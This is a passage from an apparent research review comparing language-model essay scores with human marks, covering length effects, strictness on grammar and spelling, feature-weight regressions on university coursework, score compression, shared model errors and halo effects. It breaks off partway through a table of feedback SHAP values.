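Essays with low human marks tend to be short, so anything that affects low-marked essays can look like an effect of length. In the running example, the machine's marks follow length more closely than the human's do, and the machine is slightly harder on short essays. Among all 300-word essays, its average mark is 2.4 and the human's is 2.5. But the essays that the human marks 1 also average 300 words, and the machine gives them 1.6 on average. A researcher who read only a sample of these could wrongly conclude that the machine is more lenient on short essays.

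Sorting the essays by length avoids this problem, as does correlating length with the difference between the two marks. Random error in the human marks doesn't bias either comparison as long as the error is unrelated to length. Mathew and colleagues plotted length against the human mark and found that essays with higher marks were much longer but about as easy to read. The plot doesn't show how the models treated length, because it uses only the human marks.

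Kundu and Barbosa's correlations are better evidence on this point because they cover all the essays, not just those with extreme marks. Suppose human marks correlate with length at 0.70 and a model's marks at 0.10. For essays one standard deviation shorter than average, human marks would be 0.7 standard deviations below the human average, while the model's marks would be only 0.1 below the model's average. The model would therefore be generous to short essays relative to its usual severity. The claim about length is plausible for ChatGPT-3.5, at least in this relative sense, and plausible but weaker for Llama. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, the claim still depends on the essays that Mathew and colleagues sorted by human mark.

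### Small errors in good essays

Mathew and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker, on the essays with the highest possible human mark. It flagged at least one error in every essay, and spelling errors were the most common. The models' written feedback often mentioned such errors. Mathew and colleagues suggest that the models take marks off for them, while people forgive them in a well-argued essay.

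If an essay has the highest possible human mark, a model can disagree only by giving it a lower one. If every essay contains a few errors, a model that gave a lower mark for a reason other than errors, or by chance, would still have errors to mention in its feedback.

The error counts don't settle the question either, because tolerance depends on how much each error lowers the score, and Mathew and colleagues report only what share of the flagged errors in top essays were spelling, grammar, punctuation and other types. ASAP also replaces names with placeholders such as "@PERSON1", which a spelling checker might flag as mistakes.

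In a footnote, Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that no currently available dataset can test their hypothesis about error tolerance. A partial test seems possible with ASAP++, a supplement to ASAP that contains separate human marks for the content of the Task 1 essays. Among essays with the same content mark, researchers could check whether the models' marks fall more than the raters' as errors per hundred words increase. The hypothesis also predicts that each error lowers the human mark less when the content is good. The test would still be correlational, and students who make fewer errors may also write better in ways that the content mark misses.

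In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska tested language models on three essay collections, including DREsS, and found more evidence that models are strict about language. The models often gave lower marks than people for grammar and conventions, and this bias was large and stable. But a harsher model is not necessarily more sensitive to errors. If a model gives every essay one point less for grammar than human raters do, an extra error may still lower both marks by the same amount. To show that a model gives errors more weight, researchers need to compare how steeply the two sets of marks fall as errors increase.

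### Qwen and Chinese high-school essays

Another way to compare scorers is to estimate how much weight each gives to a set of features. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) cites *Opening the blackbox of LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Wang, Chen, Huang and Lai, 2026) as an observational analysis of how language models weight textual features. Because an observational analysis doesn't alter the essays, its weights are evidence only that features correlate with scores.

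*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a conference paper from April 2026, addresses the same kind of question by comparing how human raters and Qwen, a Chinese language model, weight 16 textual features in 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The two papers may describe the same study. The conference abstract does not confirm this, but it would be unsafe to count them as independent findings.

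According to the conference abstract, Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent with those of human raters, but Qwen gave more weight to language (grammatical accuracy, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences). Human raters tolerated minor errors and gave more weight to content and visual presentation. The difference was greatest in high-scoring essays. If the finding holds up, it is a good example of scorers agreeing on marks while relying on different features.

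The result for visual presentation depends on what each scorer saw. Human raters can judge neat handwriting or layout only if they see the page, and the abstract doesn't specify whether Qwen received images or typed text. If it received typed text, it could not have rewarded presentation, and the difference would come from the information it had rather than from how it weighs features. Lacking that information would hardly affect overall agreement. If neatness correlated at 0.30 with human marks and was unrelated to everything else, a scorer that saw only the text could still correlate with the human marks at up to 0.95, so high consistency doesn't show that both scorers saw the same thing.

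The finding about high-scoring essays could also come partly from how researchers select them. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.50 with both human and machine marks, and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.70. If researchers select the quarter of essays with the highest human marks, vocabulary will correlate at 0.27 with the human marks in that group and at 0.33 with the machine marks. The selection narrows the range of the human marks more than the range of the machine marks, so the machine appears to give vocabulary more weight in good essays even though both scorers treat it the same way. Selecting by the machine marks would reverse the bias, and selecting by the average of both scorers' standardized marks would remove it in this example.

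The abstract also reports that complex vocabulary compensated for grammar and spelling errors in Qwen's ratings. This might mean only that the two features have opposite effects. If the mark rises by 0.3 points for each standard deviation of vocabulary complexity and falls by 0.3 for each standard deviation of errors, an essay one standard deviation above average on both will get the average mark. It could also mean something stronger, that errors lower the mark less when the vocabulary is complex. To test this, a regression would need a term for the product of the two features, because a plain weighted sum assumes that an error lowers the mark by the same amount in every essay.

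### GPT's ratings of summaries

Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, applied the same method to summaries instead of essays. They used SummEval, a public collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and looked at relevance (whether a summary includes the important points) and coherence (whether its sentences fit together). They correlated ratings from humans and four GPT models with readability formulas, word counts and several measures of how predictable a text is.

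Conditional perplexity had the strongest correlation with both human and GPT ratings. To calculate it, a small language model reads the source text and then predicts the summary word by word. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the actual words is one in four, the perplexity is 4. Less predictable summaries have higher perplexity. The human and GPT results may match because a summary that copies sentences from its source is easy to predict and also likely to be accurate and fluent. The correlations could then arise even if neither people nor GPT were sensitive to predictability itself.

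Entropy, ordinary perplexity and the Gini index were also near the top of the list for relevance, but all three are closely related to length. Sadeghi and colleagues estimated them from word frequencies, apparently those of the summary itself. In a summary of 32 words with no repetitions, entropy is then 5 bits, perplexity is 32 and the Gini index is 0.97. With 64 different words, the values are 6 bits, 64 and 0.98. Real summaries repeat some words, but in short texts all three measures will mostly rise with the number of words. Longer summaries also have room for more of the important points, so a correlation between these measures and relevance needs no explanation specific to GPT. Sadeghi and colleagues offer one, arguing that GPT models rely heavily on such features because the models are themselves built on probabilities, but the human ratings of relevance were correlated with these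 measures too.

People and GPT differed more on coherence. Word-level features, such as the number of syllables or difficult words, were about as important for GPT's coherence ratings as for its relevance ratings. Human ratings of coherence were more closely associated with sentence-level measures, such as the Gunning fog index. This could mean that people separate coherence from relevance more clearly than GPT does. However, Sadeghi and colleagues also found that people gave high coherence ratings both to the summaries with the fewest words, syllables and difficult words and to those with the most. Correlations understate U-shaped relationships like this one, so the human raters may have responded more to word-level features than the correlations indicate.

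Sadeghi and colleagues then tried to bring GPT's ratings closer to the human ratings by adding a prompt hint listing the features most strongly correlated with the latter. This raised the correlation between human and GPT ratings by up to 0.02 for relevance and up to 0.06 for coherence (from 0.26 to 0.32, for GPT-4.1-mini). They did not try a hint that listed irrelevant features, so the gain could come from having any list of criteria. They also report no partial correlations, so their results don't show which features GPT's ratings follow beyond those that human ratings also follow.

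### How model, prompt and corpus affect the results

Prompted language models are probably stricter about language than human raters. This finding has the broadest support, appearing in work on GPT, Llama and Qwen, and on essays by American schoolchildren, Chinese high-school students and undergraduates learning English. The evidence comes from reading essays with large scoring disagreements, estimating feature weights and comparing average trait marks. Each method has a different flaw, so the flaws are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. How much an individual error lowers a score remains unknown.

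The results for length conflict. ChatGPT-3.5's essay marks hardly correlated with length, Llama's correlated moderately, and GPT's relevance ratings for summaries clearly correlated with it. The task could explain much of this, since a summary is meant to cover the main points, whereas a story about patience can be long without being good. Length can also correlate more strongly with marks in ASAP Task 7 because lengths vary more there. Their standard deviation is about half the average, compared with a third in Task 1 and slightly less than a third in DREsS.

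Reported agreement varies even more, from QWK near zero for GPT-3.5 to about 0.6 for the strong open models that Kucia and colleagues tested on holistic scoring. Differences in prompts are one likely reason. Kucia and colleagues found that short prompts based on keywords generally worked better than long rubrics when a model had to mark several traits. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) varied three aspects of the prompt and found that which one mattered most depended on the model, so a prompt that works well for GPT may not suit Llama.

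Prompts are a less convincing explanation for differences in feature profiles. Mathew and colleagues tried adding the student's grade level to the prompt and, separately, two marked examples. Both changes could alter a model's marks, but marks from different versions of the prompt often agreed closely, which suggests that the essays stayed in much the same order. If the order stays the same, so do the Spearman correlations with length, vocabulary and errors. However, these were small changes to one template, and telling the model to ignore spelling might well change the profile.

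The choice of model affects how closely its marks correlate with human marks. On Task 1, the six models marked the same essays with the same prompt, yet their correlations with the first rater ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. The best model also depended on the corpus. Llama 3 had the highest correlation with human marks on both ASAP tasks and the lowest on DREsS, while Llama 4's stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 on all three. The instructions could explain part of this change, since the models gave a single mark on Task 1 but also marked each trait on Task 7 and DREsS. However, Llama 3 fell from first place on Task 7 to last on DREsS even though both required trait marks.

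## Regression and partial correlation on university coursework

Most comparisons of prompted scorers with human raters rely on plain correlations. Corsi and colleagues also used regression and partial correlation in their study of 761 psychology assignments, which three British universities had marked for students' degrees. They conclude that the three models they tested give more credit for linguistic features than human markers do, and that the models tend to make the same errors. The paper's tables are detailed enough to check both conclusions.

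### The assignments and the prompts

Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays. Manchester Metropolitan University (456 assignments) and Nottingham (172) supplied coursework, which included research reports and case studies as well as essays. Marks run from 0 to 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, 60–69 is an upper second, 50–59 is a lower second and 40–49 is a third.

Corsi and colleagues set aside 153 assignments to choose one of 27 prompts for each model. The prompts differed in how much of the marking criteria they included, what they told the model about the usual distribution of grades, and whether they asked it to mark directly, criterion by criterion, or by first choosing a grade band. For each model, the researchers chose the prompt with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between machine and human marks. None of the chosen prompts contained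 the university's full rubric. Including it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks and made almost no difference to Claude or GPT.

All three winning prompts stated how common each grade was at the university. For Nottingham, the prompt gave 9% Firsts, 50% upper seconds, 38% lower seconds and 3% Thirds. A model's marks could therefore differ between universities because of the prompt rather than the writing.

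The researchers also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average, called the ensemble, which gave more weight to the models that had been more accurate at that university on the first 153 assignments. They then used the other 608 assignments to measure accuracy and analyze the linguistic features.

### Five features against twenty

Human marks correlated reliably with five of the 33 linguistic features: the share of rare words, two readability formulas, and the counts of grammar and spelling errors. The ensemble's marks correlated reliably with 20 features, always in the same direction as the human marks did.

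The contrast between five and 20 exaggerates the difference. Corsi and colleagues corrected for 703 comparisons, so with 608 assignments a correlation had to reach roughly 0.15 to count as statistically significant. Suppose a feature would correlate at 0.20 with both the human and the machine marks if neither contained random error. If the machine marked consistently, the feature's correlation with its marks would pass the threshold. But if the human marks had a reliability of 0.50, the feature would correlate with them at only 0.14, which is below the threshold.

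The pattern also varied by university. The ensemble's correlation was stronger than the human one for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but for only 14 at Nottingham. Nottingham had just 138 assignments in the test set, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, and the errors for overlapping features tend to go in the same direction. Chance could therefore explain some of the contrast. Even so, the Nottingham results do not support the idea that machine marks generally correlate more strongly with language features than human marks do.

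Word count was not among the five features that correlated with human marks. Pooling the universities may have hidden a correlation, because Cambridge had the shortest assignments (1,325 words on average, against 1,730 at Manchester Metropolitan) and the highest marks. A regression that adjusts for university can remove this problem.

### What the regression explains

Corsi and colleagues reduced the features to six components. They then fitted one regression to the human marks and one to each set of machine marks, each with a term for the university. The table shows how many marks each regression adds for an assignment one standard deviation higher on a component. These figures are the published coefficients multiplied by the component's standard deviation, which can be calculated from its share of the features' variance.

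| Component | Human | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness and variety | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Length and information density | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Informal style | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Length was the strongest predictor of human marks, followed by vocabulary. Both also predicted the ensemble's marks. Together with university, the components explained 11.1% of the variance in human marks and 38.5% of the variance in the ensemble's. They explained 32.0% for GPT alone, 32.8% for Claude and 36.5% for Gemini, so averaging the models accounts for only a little of the gap between the ensemble and the human raters.

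Part of each percentage comes from the university term. Based on the published averages and spreads, university alone explains about 4% of the variance in human marks and 12% in the ensemble's, perhaps partly because the prompts revealed each university's grades. The features then account for about 7.5 percentage points in human marks and 26.5 in the ensemble's, still about 3.5 times as much.

Language and university explain 11.1% of the variance in the human marks and 38.5% of the variance in the ensemble's, but they shift the two scorers' marks by almost the same amount. Across the three universities, human marks had a standard deviation of about 10.2. The ensemble's was about 5.8, or 57% as large, which follows from dividing its slope on the human marks (0.27) by its rank correlation with them (0.47). The variances are therefore about 104 and 34, of which the regressions explain about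 11.5 and 13. Their predictions thus have standard deviations of 3.4 marks for the human raters and 3.6 for the ensemble. The unexplained variation differs much more, with a standard deviation of 9.6 marks for the human raters and 4.6 for the ensemble.

Corsi and colleagues claim that machine marking rewards linguistic features more strongly than human marking does. This is therefore true if we measure the share of variance those features explain, but not, on the whole, if we measure how many marks they add. Which comparison matters depends on how a university would use the marks. If it used them unchanged, a student with a rich vocabulary would gain about as much from the machine as from a human marker. If it ranked students by machine mark, or stretched the marks to match the human spread, language would count for more than it does under human marking.

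The regressions adjust for university but not for the kind of assignment, which could matter at Manchester Metropolitan. The ensemble marked research reports there 6.0 marks lower than the human markers did, but coursework essays only 1.4 marks lower. Reports probably differ from essays in vocabulary and sentence structure, so the components may partly reflect whether an assignment is a report. If human markers gave reports and other work the same average mark, a 4.6-mark gap between the ensemble's averages for the two would account for about 12% of the variance in its marks at that university. Comparing only assignments that answer the same question would remove this problem, but the 761 assignments answer 87 different questions.

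### Could noisy human marks explain the gap?

The models mark very consistently. Corsi and colleagues took 165 assignments from across the range of marks and had each model mark them five times. The intraclass correlation between runs, which measures how closely repeated marks agree, was at least 0.968. The reliability of the human marks is unknown because each assignment had only one.

Random error in human marks lowers the share of variance that features can explain. The features and university explain 38.5% of the variance in the ensemble's marks but 11.1% of the variance in human marks. Random error alone could account for this difference if the human marks had a reliability of 0.29. For the difference from GPT, the single model with the lowest share, the reliability would have to be 0.35. Both values are below the 0.47 to 0.93 that Corsi and colleagues quote for human markers, although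 reliability in the worse of the two years in Laming's study was about that low.

At Cambridge, the ensemble's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.68. A scorer that is independent of a marker's random errors cannot correlate with the marks at more than the square root of their reliability, so the Cambridge marks must have a reliability of at least about 0.46, or 0.32 if the correlation is at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. Random error in the human marks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap at Cambridge, where the ensemble's correlations with most features exceeded those of the human marks.

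Unreliability in the human marks could still explain a good part of the gap. With a reliability of 0.47, the features and university would explain 24% of the variance in true human marks, which would close nearly half of the gap with the ensemble and 60% of the gap with GPT. The rest would have to come from something that human markers agree on and the features don't measure, such as the quality of the argument or knowledge of the subject.

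### How much of the agreement the features account for

Under the lens model, these regressions can account for only part of the agreement between human and machine marks. Human marks correlate with the predictions of their regression at √0.111 = 0.333, and the ensemble's marks correlate with the predictions of theirs at √0.385 = 0.620. Even if the two sets of predictions were perfectly correlated, they could contribute only 0.333 × 0.620 = 0.21 to the total correlation of 0.47.

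The published coefficients imply that the predictions correlate at about 0.9. With that value for G, the equation becomes

$$0.47 = 0.9 \times 0.333 \times 0.620 \;+\; 0.38 \times \sqrt{0.889} \times \sqrt{0.615} = 0.19 + 0.28$$

More than half of the agreement therefore comes from something outside the predictions. Noise in the human marks would not change this proportion, because it shrinks the total correlation and the human regression's correlation by the same factor. Removing differences between universities reduces the features' part further, to at most about 0.15 out of 0.44.

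In the announcement of an earlier report from the project by ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that supported it, project psychologist Deborah Talmi said that relying on the best current models "favours linguistic style over the substance of sound academic judgement". The regressions can't establish that, because none of the 33 features measures substance. The 0.28 might partly reflect human raters and models both responding to substance. It might also reflect nonlinear effects of language, or effects of the fifth of the features' variance that the components leave out.

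### Is sentence complexity a feature that only machines reward?

Corsi and colleagues' clearest claim about a specific difference between the models and human raters concerns sentence complexity and readability. The coefficient for this feature was 0.34 (standard error 0.08) for the ensemble and 0.01 (standard error 0.17) for human marks. It was also significant for each of the three models separately. But the 95% confidence interval for the human coefficient runs from −0.32 to 0.34, so it just reaches the ensemble's value.

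If the two coefficients were independent, their difference of 0.33 would have a standard error of 0.19, making it 1.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.08). They are not independent, because both regressions use the same assignments. The residuals correlate at about 0.38, the value of C in the lens equation, so the chance errors in the two coefficients partly cancel:

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.17^2 - 2 \times 0.38 \times 0.08 \times 0.17} = 0.16$$

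The difference is then 2.1 standard errors (p = 0.04).

The ensemble's marks also vary less than the human marks, which lowers its coefficient. Rescaling them to the human spread would raise the coefficient from 0.34 to 0.60 (0.34/0.57), and the difference would be 3.4 standard errors. The table shows the results of both tests for all six components.

| Component | Human coefficient (standard error) | Ensemble coefficient (standard error) | Difference, in standard errors | Same, after stretching |
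|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.73 (0.06) | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.01 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.08) | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Length | 0.98 (0.19) | 0.84 (0.09) | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.11 (0.22) | 0.01 (0.10) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conversational versus formal | −0.52 (0.26) | 0.14 (0.12) | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Informal style | 0.14 (0.41) | −0.11 (0.19) | −0.7 | −0.8 |

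When effects are measured in marks, the evidence is strongest for a difference in conversational versus formal style. It is the only difference that remains significant after a Holm correction for six tests, though barely. Corsi and colleagues don't highlight it, presumably because neither coefficient was significant on its own (p = 0.051 and 0.255).

When its marks are stretched to match the spread of the human marks, the ensemble seems to reward vocabulary, sentence complexity and length more than human markers do. The difference for length may come from the stretching itself, because the human spread includes random error and matching it stretches the machine marks too far. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.47, matching the spread of the true marks would raise the ensemble's coefficient for length only to 1.01, close to the human 0.98. The coefficients for sentence complexity would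 still differ (0.41 for the ensemble and 0.01 for human markers), so the evidence that machines give it extra credit is reasonable but not conclusive.

### Score compression

For every ten-mark increase in the human mark, the models' marks rose by only 2.5 to 3 marks on average. The ensemble's marks were 11.9 too low for Firsts, 1.7 too low for assignments with human marks of 60 to 64, and 11.6 too high for those with human marks below 50.

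Part of this is regression to the mean, since the researchers sorted the assignments by human mark. But the narrow spread is real, because it appears in every model at every university even without sorting.

A narrow spread also reduces squared error when a scorer predicts human marks with limited accuracy. The error is lowest when the standard deviation of the predicted marks equals that of the human marks multiplied by the correlation, here 10.2 × 0.47, or 4.8. The ensemble's standard deviation was 5.8, so its marks were slightly too spread out by this standard. Choosing prompts by RMSE would also have favoured a narrow spread.

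Corsi and colleagues tried to correct Claude's marks in two ways. Adding 3.9 to each mark, to make up for Claude's severity, raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced the average gap from the human marks from 7.4 to 6.7 marks. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average gap to 7.6. Where Claude had correctly identified Firsts and Thirds, stretching moved its marks closer to the human marks, but it also enlarged every ranking error. In the earlier comparison of prompts, an instruction to use the full scale did not improve any model's accuracy.

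As a baseline, a scorer that gave every assignment its university's average human mark would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the human marks.

| University | RMSE if every assignment got the average | Ensemble | Best single model | Worst single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Nottingham | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

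At Nottingham, Claude and GPT did worse than this baseline, largely because they marked too harshly. The models' main limitation is therefore that they predict individual human marks poorly, and a wider range of marks would not fix that.

### Errors that the models share

All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues calculate for independent errors. This comparison is weak evidence of shared judgment, because three programs that each assigned a random mark between 59 and 63 would all mark every First too low and every Third too high.

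The partial correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors avoid this problem because they hold the human mark constant. They equal the partial correlations between the models' marks, because a model's mark and its error have the same residuals after regression on the human mark. For example, Claude's slope on the human mark is 0.30, so for an assignment with a human mark ten above average, the regression predicts a Claude mark three above average and an error seven below average. If Claude's mark is actually five above average, its error is five below average, and both are two more than predicted.

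Noise in the human marks could produce some of this correlation, since two accurate models would agree about quality that a noisy marker missed. The models' pooled correlations with human marks were 0.42 to 0.49. If we take 0.44 as typical, a partial correlation of 0.76 implies that two models' marks correlate at about 0.81. The table shows what the partial correlation would be if we held constant the true human mark instead of the observed one.

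| Assumed reliability of the human marks | Partial correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.24 | 0.00 |

Across all the assignments, noise in the human marks could explain the models' agreement with each other without any shared error only if the reliability of those marks were about 0.24, or 0.20 if the models' correlations with human marks were 0.40. Ordinary marking error is too small to explain why the models agree more closely with each other than with the human markers.

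The evidence for shared error differs between the universities, however. Corsi and colleagues report intraclass correlations between individual models' marks of 0.79 at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.65 at Nottingham and 0.69 at Cambridge. These slightly understate the ordinary correlations because they count differences in severity as disagreement. Dividing the product of two models' correlations with the human marks by these values gives the reliability of the human marks at which shared error would disappear. This is at most about 0.17 at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.30 at Nottingham and 0.57 at Cambridge. Essay marks could quite plausibly have a reliability of 0.57, so the Cambridge results don't require shared error. The results from Manchester Metropolitan, which supplied 60% of the test set, almost certainly do.

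All three models marked research reports lower than human markers did, by 5.4 to 6.6 marks on average. The models may share an incorrect standard for what a report should contain, or the human markers may have been generous to reports.

The measured features explain less than half of the similarity between the models' scores. By the same lens calculation as before, the features and university can account for at most 0.35 of the correlation of about 0.81 between any two models. The rest must come from something else the models respond to, which could be a real quality of the work or a preference that none of the features captures. Because the models score so similarly, adding a second one has limited benefit. The ensemble was not significantly better than the best single model at any of the three universities, and the models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they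 agreed with the human markers least.

### Adding features to a GPT score

In *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model*, Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) had the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 score 12,100 essays from TOEFL11, a collection written by candidates for the TOEFL English test. They then tested whether adding linguistic features improved the prediction of the human scores. Corsi and colleagues cite a QWK of 0.39 for GPT's scores alone and 0.62 with the features added.

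Corsi and colleagues tested whether features predict machine marks better than human ones, while Mizumoto and Eguchi tested whether adding features to GPT-3's score improves predictions of human scores. A large improvement suggests that human scores varied with features of the language that GPT-3's scores did not fully reflect, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the machine gave language too much weight.

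The gain of 0.23 may overstate how much the features contributed. Combining them with GPT's score requires fitting a model to human scores, and fitting can raise QWK just by correcting the severity and spread of the scores. Those two corrections alone raised QWK by 0.10 for Claude's marks on the university assignments.

The published figures for the university assignments allow a rough version of Mizumoto and Eguchi's test. The ensemble's mark alone explains 0.47², or 22%, of the variance in human marks. If the components and university are added, the total is the 11.1% that they explain plus the part of the remainder that the ensemble's residuals explain:

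$$0.111 + 0.889 \times 0.38^2 = 0.24$$

The gain is about two percentage points, and adding eight predictors to a regression on 608 assignments would produce a gain of about one point by chance. These features therefore add almost nothing to the prediction of the human mark once the ensemble's mark is known. The difference from 2023 could reflect better models, but it could also arise because TOEFL essays test English, which gave their human raters more reason to reward language than psychology lecturers had.

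## Evidence from trait scores and written explanations

In the studies described so far, software measured the linguistic features of the essays. A scorer can also provide evidence itself by marking separate traits or giving reasons for a mark. These trait scores and explanations don't necessarily show how the scorer reached its overall mark, because they could instead be based on that mark.

### Which traits go with the overall mark

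*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 teachers with five language models on 20 stories by German pupils in years 7 and 8. Teachers and models marked each story from 1 to 6 on nine criteria, such as plot logic and spelling, and overall. Three to seven teachers marked each story, and the researchers averaged their marks. Each model marked each story ten times.

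The researchers then correlated the marks on each criterion with the overall marks. For both teachers and models, plot logic and sentence structure correlated more strongly with the overall mark than the headline did. For teachers, the main part of the story was also among the strongest predictors. GPT-4's overall marks were more closely related to spelling and vivid language, while the pattern for OpenAI's o1 was closer to the teachers'. Seßler and colleagues warn that models may give surface features too much weight.

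Twenty stories are too few to rank the criteria with confidence. GPT-4's marks on different criteria all correlated with each other at 0.75 or more, but the 95% confidence interval around 0.75 runs from 0.46 to 0.90. The order of the criteria may also have mattered, because a language model's output depends on what it has just written. The published list has spelling ninth and the overall judgment tenth. If the prompt kept that order, GPT-4 produced its overall mark straight after its spelling mark.

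Two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, had much weaker correlations between criteria. Seßler and colleagues suggest that these models may score each criterion more independently. Random error is a simpler explanation, because the scores from each model's ten runs hardly agreed, with intraclass correlations of −0.04 and 0.01.

### Harsher marks for grammar

Trait marks can also show where a model is stricter than people. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* gives the average difference between model and human marks for each trait. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of the five models tested, when the prompt gave only the trait names and the 1-to-5 scale. The last column gives the estimated QWK if the model's average matched the human average.

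| Collection and trait | Model minus human | QWK | QWK with equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
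| DREsS: organization | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| DREsS: language | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The estimate uses another way of writing QWK:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_H\,s_M}{s_H^2+s_M^2+d^2}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of marks, s_H and s_M are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. For grammar, the standard deviations are 0.69 and 0.54, so a QWK of 0.20 implies a correlation of 0.50. If the two averages were equal, QWK would be 0.49.

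Most of the gap between grammar and cohesion therefore comes from severity. Llama gives grammar marks about a point lower than people do, but it ranks the essays on grammar nearly as well as on cohesion. Once the averages match on DREsS, its marks agree with human marks more closely on language than on content. Similarly, on the German stories, GPT-4's and o1's marks correlated with teachers' marks at 0.85 and 0.81 on spelling, but only at 0.33 and 0.13 on the introduction. O1's average marks were higher than the teachers' on every criterion except spelling, where its average was half a point lower.

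Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska suggest that Llama was strict because the prompt did not say who the writers were, whereas human raters make allowances for learners. Adding the full rubric hardly helped, and the grammar marks were still 0.95 points too low. o1 was less lenient on spelling than on other criteria even when the prompt said that the writer was 13 years old, although the difference between its spelling marks and the teachers' was not statistically significant.

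The same study found that Llama did not generally favor long essays more than people did. On ASAP 2.0, which contains American school essays with a single holistic mark, length correlated at 0.71 with human marks and 0.47 with Llama's. The figures were 0.37 and 0.39 on DREsS, and 0.18 and 0.33 on ELLIPSE. Noise in the human marks is unlikely to explain the ELLIPSE difference. The estimated reliability of two raters' averaged marks in that collection is 0.67, and correcting for it would raise the human correlation only to 0.22.

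### The halo effect

Marks for different traits may not be independent, because a rater's overall impression of an essay can influence the mark for each trait. This is called the halo effect. For example, if a student deserves a 5 for argument and a 2 for spelling, a rater who is impressed by the argument might give the spelling a 4.

Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so trait marks should correlate somewhat even without it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove this real correlation with a Rasch model, which predicts the marks for an essay of a given quality. If a rater's grammar and organization marks tend to be higher than predicted on the same essays, the rater may be showing halo. On 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the residuals (actual marks minus predicted marks) for different traits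 correlated at 0.15 to 0.49 for the 12 language models tested, with an average of 0.26.

It is unclear whether this is more halo than people show. Sunkavalli first compared these figures with the residual correlations of trained raters on two ASAP tasks, which were 0.00 to 0.07 on one task and 0.26 on the other. This suggested that the models had more halo. But when a single Rasch model included both the models' and the people's marks for the same traits of the same ASAP essays, the human figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The median for the models was 0.19 on one task and 0.37 on the other, and no model exceeded the human rater with more halo. The human marks were the same in both analyses, so the statistic depends heavily on which other raters are in the Rasch model.

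Asking for each trait in a separate request lowered the median residual correlation for six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. Part of the halo therefore came from producing all the marks in one response, which supports Seßler and colleagues' explanation for the high correlations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' academic English, also found that models tended to agree better with people when they assessed each criterion separately. Each request still included the whole essay, so a shared impression could still have influenced the marks.

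Good agreement with human raters on a trait doesn't show that a model judged that trait. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found that when models gave second-language writing only a holistic mark, that mark sometimes correlated with human trait marks more strongly than the models' own trait marks did. If grammar correlates with overall proficiency at 0.90, and a model's holistic mark correlates with proficiency at 0.80, the holistic mark will correlate with grammar at about 0.72 even when the model gives grammar no special weight.

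The halo effect also complicates the finding about spelling in the German stories. A high correlation between the spelling mark and the overall mark could mean that spelling influenced GPT-4's overall judgment, or that its overall impression influenced the spelling mark.

### Praise and criticism in feedback

In the second half of their study, Mathew and colleagues examined the explanations that GPT and Llama models wrote alongside their marks. They listed terms for each trait in the rubric, found the feedback sentences that used them, and had a language model classify each mention as praise or criticism. They kept only classifications with a confidence above 0.9.

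Essays with higher marks received more praise and less criticism. The pattern was clearest on DREsS, where praise often appeared in more than 80% of the feedback on high-scoring essays. It was weaker for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions on ASAP Task 1, whose rubric does not define these as separate traits.

Mathew and colleagues then fitted an XGBoost proxy model to predict each model's marks from the number of times its feedback praised or criticized each trait. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features behind it, to estimate how much each count mattered. The table shows each trait's share of the summed average SHAP values for ASAP Task 7, the story about patience.

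| Feedback about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
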